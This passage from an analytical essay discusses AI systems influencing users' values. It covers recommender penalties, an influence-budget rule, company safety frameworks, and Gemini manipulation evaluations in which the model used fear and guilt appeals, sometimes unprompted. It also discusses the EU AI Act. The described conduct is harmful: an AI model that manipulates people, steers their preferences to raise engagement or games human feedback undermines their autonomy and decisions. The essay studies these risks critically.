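| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender scored very well under the preferences it had produced, but its recommendations had no value under the users' original preferences. The penalty reversed this. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that few companies would accept willingly, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. A company that already used the one-step recommender would lose only about 8%. The penalised recommenders' higher sum is less informative than it looks, because they were trained to maximise it.

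All the users were simulated. They followed a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and the researchers chose conditions in which a long-term recommender would gain by changing those preferences. The recommenders in the table trained directly on these simulated users, but a company would probably have to train on its network's imitation of its users to avoid experimenting on real people. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained on a network's imitation of the simulated users. Without the penalty, the long-term recommender scored 6.40 by current preferences and −1.24 by initial ones. With it, the scores were 5.48 and 5.61.

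The network was less reliable for checking recommenders. It ranked them correctly, but it estimated that the unpenalised one in the table would score 1.28 by initial preferences, when its true score was −0.08. A company that checked only whether the estimated score was positive would have approved that recommender.

This method would be harder to use on a chatbot. A "preference" in the simulation is whatever explains the user's next choice, which the researchers acknowledge does not capture long-term preferences. To penalise a chatbot for making the woman with the job offer more ambitious, its developer would need evidence of what she cares about in general, perhaps from occasional questionnaires. Simpler safeguards are not a reliable substitute, since extra safety data and filtering sometimes failed or backfired in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

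### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit instead of a penalty, so that no amount of engagement can compensate for too much influence. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at step *t* between the person's average expected state under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy. Their bounded influence rule requires that

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ<sub>max</sub> at every step,

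where *B* is a total budget and δ<sub>max</sub> is meant to be the largest shift allowed in a single step.

Suppose a company measures value priorities monthly and sets the budget *B* at 1 point and the step limit δ<sub>max</sub> at 0.3. Each month, its chatbot moves the woman 0.1 points further towards personal values than she would have gone without it. After three months the gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which use 0.6 of the budget. In the fourth month the gap reaches 0.4 and exceeds the step limit, although it grew by only 0.1 that month. If the chatbot had instead moved her 0.3 points at once and kept her there, the gap would never have exceeded the step limit. The total would have reached 1.2 in the fourth month and exceeded the budget, although the gap had not grown since the first month.

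As written, the step limit restricts how far Ruth is from the baseline, not how fast she moves. To limit speed, it would have to compare this month's gap with last month's. The budget also counts a lasting change again every month, so even a gap of 0.05 would use it up in 20 months. Over a long period, the rule would forbid almost any lasting influence, including the conversations that helped Ruth change her mind about animals. A developer could avoid this by counting only new movement.

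Using averages causes another problem, because a chatbot equally likely to make the woman much more or much less ambitious might show no gap. The definition of influence in Carroll and colleagues' later work avoids this by comparing the probabilities of all the states she might reach. Kanwal and Tran offer their rule as an untested sketch, and these faults look fixable, but choosing the baseline is a more serious problem.

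### Who chooses the baseline

Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on culture and on the person's stage of life. For a teaching system, the baseline might be a human tutor, who also changes pupils. They accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone is already heading towards addiction or violence, since an AI that left their development unchanged would still meet it.

A company has an interest in choosing a lenient baseline. For example, it could compare its chatbot with its competitors' and report that it has no unusual influence. But in Rahman and colleagues' study, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved participants towards personal values, so comparing the three with one another would have mostly hidden the shift. Companies should at least publish the baseline they use.

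A baseline fixed at the user's initial values would encourage reward lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues simulated what might happen if circumstances then changed abruptly. People adapted quickly after the shock when assistants pulled them a tenth of the way towards the assistants' estimates of their values at each step, but remained badly adapted when assistants pulled them half the way. Recovery was slowest when assistants had a strong influence but updated their estimates by less than a tenth at each step. However, faster updating also makes the estimates follow any changes the assistant has caused in the user's values.

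A comparison group would avoid both problems. A company could randomly give some consenting users a version with less memory or a different leaning. Those users' values could keep developing, providing a baseline that changes over time. The comparison would show the average effect of the difference between versions, but not how a particular user would have developed with a different version.

Kanwal and Tran also suggest a precaution that requires less knowledge of her values. When an AI is unsure what someone wants, it should favour actions that keep that person's options open. The chatbot might suggest that she ask the company for another week, or ask whether she could work remotely for the first six months. She would sometimes lose an opportunity this way, but a wrong guess about her values would do less damage.

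### What developers promise

AI companies have written rules about how their models may influence people. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. The constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI's model spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis as a possible form of steering.

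Owen's assistant would clearly break Anthropic's rule. The woman's chatbot is a harder case, because a model with an accidental leaning towards careers has no agenda and nothing it would be uncomfortable disclosing. Models can also learn to break written principles like this one if later training rewards behaviour that conflicts with them.

Companies make separate commitments in their safety frameworks, which specify the dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, included persuasion, and the company later rated GPT-4o as medium risk for it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle the risk through its model spec, restrictions on political use and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's October 2024 policy left persuasion out because the company thought it was not yet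 understood well enough.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under the current version (2026), a model reaches the critical level for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe additional harm could reasonably be expected as a result. Before releasing such a model externally, the company would have to prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

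The threshold is high, and Google DeepMind calls it exploratory. It also covers only misuse, in which someone deliberately uses the model to manipulate people, so it would not apply to a leaning that a chatbot picked up by accident. In April 2026 the company introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, none of which covers manipulation. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

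All three companies have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore committed to assessing this risk whether or not their own frameworks include it.

### What the tests have found

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Google's published manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro, a predecessor of the Gemini 4 models. The study included nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided imaginary money between two funds, or compared two invented food supplements.

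About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini, which had the secret goal of moving them towards one side. One version of Gemini was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The other was not given those instructions and was told not to deceive anyone. Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement.

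The researchers used an automated judge to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the secret goal. Appeals to fear were among the most common tactics. The 8.8% rate is a warning for any business that gives a chatbot something to sell, because the model sometimes used manipulative tactics without being told to. The rate does not apply to ordinary conversations, in which a chatbot has no secret goal.

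Conversations changed opinions about policies and investments more than the cards did. The results for supplements were mixed. When not instructed to manipulate, Gemini was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences, perhaps because its safety training made it duller on health, where participants rated it as more repetitive and less engaging.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. On policy, the two versions of Gemini did not differ significantly in their effect, despite the large difference in tactics. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those that disparaged other groups were more likely to. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used more manipulative tactics with people who resisted. But the correlations fit Sabour and colleagues' finding that giving a manipulative chatbot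 a list of psychological tactics did not make it more effective.

To judge a chatbot's influence, a company therefore has to test it on people, which is slow and expensive, rather than count manipulative phrases in its replies. It probably has to run these tests in several countries, because in 22 of 24 comparisons, results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States. A test on investments is also a poor guide to a chatbot's influence on health topics.

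Akbulut and colleagues measured opinions and actions in a single session, so their results do not show whether people's values changed or whether any effect lasted. Testing a version of the chatbot with no secret goal would also have shown what happens in normal use, which matters more for most users.

### What the EU's ban covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, and systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The first applies only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise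 have made.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, fines for breaking it can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Owen's case meets several of these conditions. The company deliberately used hidden techniques, and they changed what he ate and where he gave money. But unless the change damaged his health or finances, he probably didn't suffer significant harm in the Act's sense. The company's conduct might therefore be lawful under Article 5, even though it was the clearest wrong in the discussion of legitimacy. Owen might have a stronger claim under consumer law, since many countries prohibit undisclosed paid promotion.

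Slow, unplanned changes in values are even less likely to fall under the ban. The Act's preamble recognises that harm can accumulate over time, so slowness alone is not a defence, but the other conditions are hard to prove. If the woman signs the contract after two years of advice that favoured her career, she has made a decision, but she cannot show what she would have decided without the chatbot. The company might be able to estimate the chatbot's average effect from its own data, but an average would not show whether it changed her decision. Harm is also hard to identify if she is happy in the new city.

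An accidental leaning may also be hard to call purposefully manipulative. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 do take into account systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for instance by gaming human feedback. That could cover a chatbot like those Williams and colleagues trained, but it seems less likely to cover one that merely mentions careers first.

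Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of bypassing someone's reasoning from the harm that results. Article 5 applies only when there is harm of the second kind. Experiments cannot test for that harm directly because causing participants significant harm would be unethical, so even a good evaluation measures something milder than what the law forbids.

Lawmakers could drop the harm requirement and ban manipulation itself. This would protect Owen, but courts would depend heavily on a definition of manipulation, which experts still dispute. A ban on all persuasive AI would be much worse. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, point out that almost anything can persuade someone, so such a ban would have to cover a large share of AI or leave many loopholes. It would also do little about foreign systems or models that people can download and run themselves. Requiring companies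 to measure influence and share the data with independent researchers would probably achieve more, because hardly anyone outside the companies could now detect a slow change in users' values.

### What users can do

The AI Act separately requires companies, from August 2026, to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. This prevents one kind of deception but offers little protection against influence. Burtell and Woodside expected that an AI could persuade people even when they knew it was an AI, and later experiments have confirmed this. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces suggests that a label may even increase the influence.

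General warnings also failed in the experiments on biased autocomplete. More specific information might work better. If Owen's assistant had displayed the name of the campaign group paying for its recipes, he would have had a reason to change assistants, but a notice that "AI can be biased" would not have helped him. No experiment described here has tested whether this kind of disclosure limits influence on values.

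Burtell and Woodside suggest that a second AI could warn people about false or misleading claims. How much this would help depends on whether being truthful means only avoiding falsehoods or also avoiding misleading people with true statements. The woman's chatbot could be truthful in the narrower sense, since everything it says about her career may be correct. The second AI would have to detect how little the chatbot says about her partner, and it might miss this if it had the same leaning.

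For the same reason, asking several chatbots is a weaker precaution than it seems. She would learn more from someone who knows her and disagrees, or from asking the chatbot for the best case for staying. It would also help to write down her view before she starts. She could then see whether it had changed, and ask whether it changed because she had learned something or only because she had spent an hour thinking about careers.

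Waiting is probably the easiest protection. The effect that Rahman and colleagues found faded so quickly that waiting overnight before signing might remove much of a similar shift. Waiting would help less against a persuasive argument, whose effects can last for weeks.

The ability to leave an assistant matters most when people use it for a long time. A right to take her plans and correspondence to a competitor would make it easier for the woman to leave. Her own letters and calendar would be useful to a new assistant, but she should be careful about taking the old one's summary of what she cares about, which could carry its leaning across. Leaving also does not undo the old assistant's influence. X users who switched off the algorithm still followed the accounts it had led them to, and someone who leaves an assistant may similarly need to look again at the subscriptions, habits and friendships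 it encouraged.
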